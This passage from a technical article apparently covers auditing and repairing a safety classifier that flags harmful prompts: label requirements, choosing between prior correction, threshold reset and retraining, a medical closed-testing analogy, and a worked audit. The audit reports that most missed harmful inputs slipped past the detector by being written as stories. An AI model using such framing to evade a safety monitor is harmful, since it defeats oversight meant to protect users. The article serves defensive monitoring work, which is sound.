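The paper also covers setting a separate threshold for each of K classes. To bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value, an audit needs on the order of ε⁻² log K labels per class, or K ε⁻² log K in total. Halving the tolerated error therefore quadruples the labels. Going from 10 classes to 100 doubles the number per class and raises the total twentyfold. The paper proves that no method using a fixed number of labels per class can beat this rate in the worst case.

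Their procedure uses order statistics, like the rule for setting a threshold on benign prompts. Each class needs at least

log(δ/2K) / log(1 − α)

examples before the procedure can set a useful threshold, where α is the miss rate the operator accepts and δ is the risk of being wrong about any class. For eight kinds of harm, a required TPR of 90% and 95% confidence, this is 55 harmful examples of each kind. With exactly 55, the threshold has to be the lowest score among them, which may flag a great deal of benign traffic.

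If one kind of harm makes up 0.05% of traffic, an operator has to label about 110,000 randomly sampled items to find 55 examples of it. Operators will usually have to combine a random audit for the overall rates with red-team prompts for the rarest harms, though the red-team prompts only measure performance on known attacks.

### Choosing the repair

Before looking at the results, the operator should write down a false-positive budget and the lowest acceptable TPR, overall and for each important harm. The audit then proceeds in four steps:

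1. Measure the FPR, the TPR for each kind of harm and, if anyone uses the scores as probabilities, their calibration.
2. Try every threshold on the audit data and find the highest TPR within the budget.
3. Refit the detector on part of the audit and measure its TPR at the same FPR on the rest.
4. Compare all of these with the required TPR, using confidence intervals.

| Result of the audit | Repair |
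|---|---|
| FPR and TPR meet the requirements, and any probabilities in use are accurate | No change |
| FPR and TPR within each class are unchanged, but the probabilities are wrong by the factor that the new harmful share predicts | Prior correction |
| The current threshold fails, but another one within the budget meets the required TPR | Threshold reset |
| No threshold within the budget meets the required TPR, but the refitted detector does | Retraining |
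| Even the refitted detector falls short | New features, a second detector or a different requirement |
| The confidence interval includes the required TPR | More labels |

Prior correction can be the right fix even when the detector meets its FPR and TPR requirements. If the probabilities are wrong in a way that prior correction can't fix, the operator needs to refit the whole score-to-probability map. If a threshold reset and retraining would both meet the requirements, the operator has to decide whether the extra detection justifies retraining.

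An operator can check a proposed prior correction as labels arrive. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops a test for this with no sample size fixed in advance. A simple version for a harm detector would keep a running product, starting at 1, and multiply it for each labelled input by the corrected probability of the observed label divided by the old one. If the correction lowers an input's probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.29, the factor is 0.71/0.10, or 7.1, if the input turns out to be benign, and 0.29/0.90, or 0.32, if it is harmful. When the old probabilities are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the operator continues. Reaching 20 is good evidence against the old probabilities, but it doesn't prove that prior shift is the reason, since overconfident scores could produce the same result.

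### The closed testing procedure in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar choice when a model that predicts a patient's risk moves to a new hospital. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, consider four options for a logistic regression model:

- keep the original model
- add a constant to every patient's log-odds
- add a constant and multiply the log-odds by a common slope
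- re-estimate the weight of every predictor

The middle two keep the patients in the same order when the slope is positive, so they correspond to recalibration. Re-estimating the weights corresponds to refitting a detector's last layer.

The procedure compares the fully re-estimated model first with the original, then with a model that changes only the constant, and finally with one that changes the constant and the slope. If the re-estimated model doesn't fit the new data significantly better in one of these tests, the procedure stops and uses the other model. This order kept the chance of an unnecessary update near 5%, although it was slightly higher in small samples.

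One example was a model for identifying slow-growing prostate cancers, which 20% of the original patients and 49% of the new ones had. The re-estimated model fitted far better than the original, but not significantly better than the original with only its constant changed (p = 0.40), so the procedure chose the new constant. Re-estimating all seven weights on 278 patients would have made the predictions too extreme. The change in prevalence accounts for only about 1.4 of the fitted constant of 2.58 on the log-odds scale, so something else must have changed too, but a single constant was enough to correct for both.

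Later work supports preferring simple updates when labels are scarce. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that neither closed testing nor continual refitting ever beat simple recalibration, and both often needed substantially more data to match it. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) applied a 2015 score to four later surveys, in which about a tenth of the students reported an attempt. Refitting the score's 14 predictors on 250 new labels lowered AUROC by about 0.04, while changing only the constant term left the ranking intact. With 2,000 labels, the new constant term gave close calibration in at least 92% of repetitions.

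These results come from settings in which the old ranking still worked. For example, the frozen suicide-risk score kept an AUROC between 0.852 and 0.860 throughout. The results are good evidence against refitting unnecessarily on a few dozen harmful examples, but they don't show that recalibration can handle a new jailbreak.

Closed testing also chooses updates by statistical significance, which is not the criterion in the decision rule above. In Vergouwe and colleagues' study of brain injuries, it chose full re-estimation even though this raised AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.85. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* criticises such procedures for testing statistical rather than clinical significance, and for not checking whether an update restores enough performance. A harm detector's overall fit can improve significantly while its TPR at a 1% FPR stays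 far too low. The tests also count every re-estimated weight, which is a practical obstacle because a probe may have thousands of weights but only a hundred harmful examples to fit them. Comparing the detectors on labels not used in the refit avoids both problems.

### A worked audit

Suppose the score alarm goes off in the histogram example. The operator allows an FPR of at most 3% and requires a TPR of at least 80%. According to the label-free estimate, the harmful share has halved to 0.5%. The operator samples 10,000 inputs from a week's traffic of one million and has people label them.

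| Score band | Inputs per 100,000 | Labels | Harmful inputs found | Estimated harmful inputs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 499 | 500 | 302 | 301 |
| Middle | 1,941 | 1,500 | 123 | 159 |
| Low, not flagged | 97,560 | 8,000 | 44 | 537 |

The estimated total is 997 harmful inputs per 100,000, of which the detector flags 460, so the TPR is 46%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 44 missed inputs, each of which represents about 12 harmful inputs per 100,000.

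The operator next lowers the threshold until the weighted FPR reaches 3%. Only three of the 44 missed inputs cross it, which raises the TPR to 50%. The operator reads the missed inputs and finds that so few cross because 40 of them are harmful requests written as stories.

For the refit, the operator splits the audit in half by user account, so that near-copies of one attacker's prompts don't end up in both halves. The operator trains the detector on one half and on new red-team prompts written as stories, then sets the new threshold to give a 3% FPR on separate benign prompts. On the other half, the refitted detector catches 19 of the 22 harmful inputs that the old one missed and 202 of the 212 that the old one caught.

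| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Current FPR | 2.0% | 1.96% to 2.03% |
| Current TPR | 46% | 39% to 54% |
| Best TPR of the old detector at an FPR of 3% | 50% | 42% to 58% |
| TPR of the refitted detector at an FPR of 3% | 90% | 79% to 96% |

The harmful share hasn't fallen, so a prior correction based on the label-free estimate would be a mistake. A threshold reset can't reach 80%, since even the top of its interval is 58%. The operator should retrain. It is less certain that this refit is good enough to deploy, because the lower end of its interval is just below the requirement and the estimate rests on only 22 previously missed inputs. Labelling another 8,000 unflagged inputs would roughly triple that sample.

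If the harmful users had left, reviewers would have found about four harmful inputs in the low band instead of 44. The estimated TPR would be 90%, with an interval from 78% to 97%. An operator with a fixed false-positive budget would leave the threshold alone, perhaps after labelling a few thousand more inputs to rule out a TPR below 80%. An operator who minimises expected cost would correct the prior to 0.5%.
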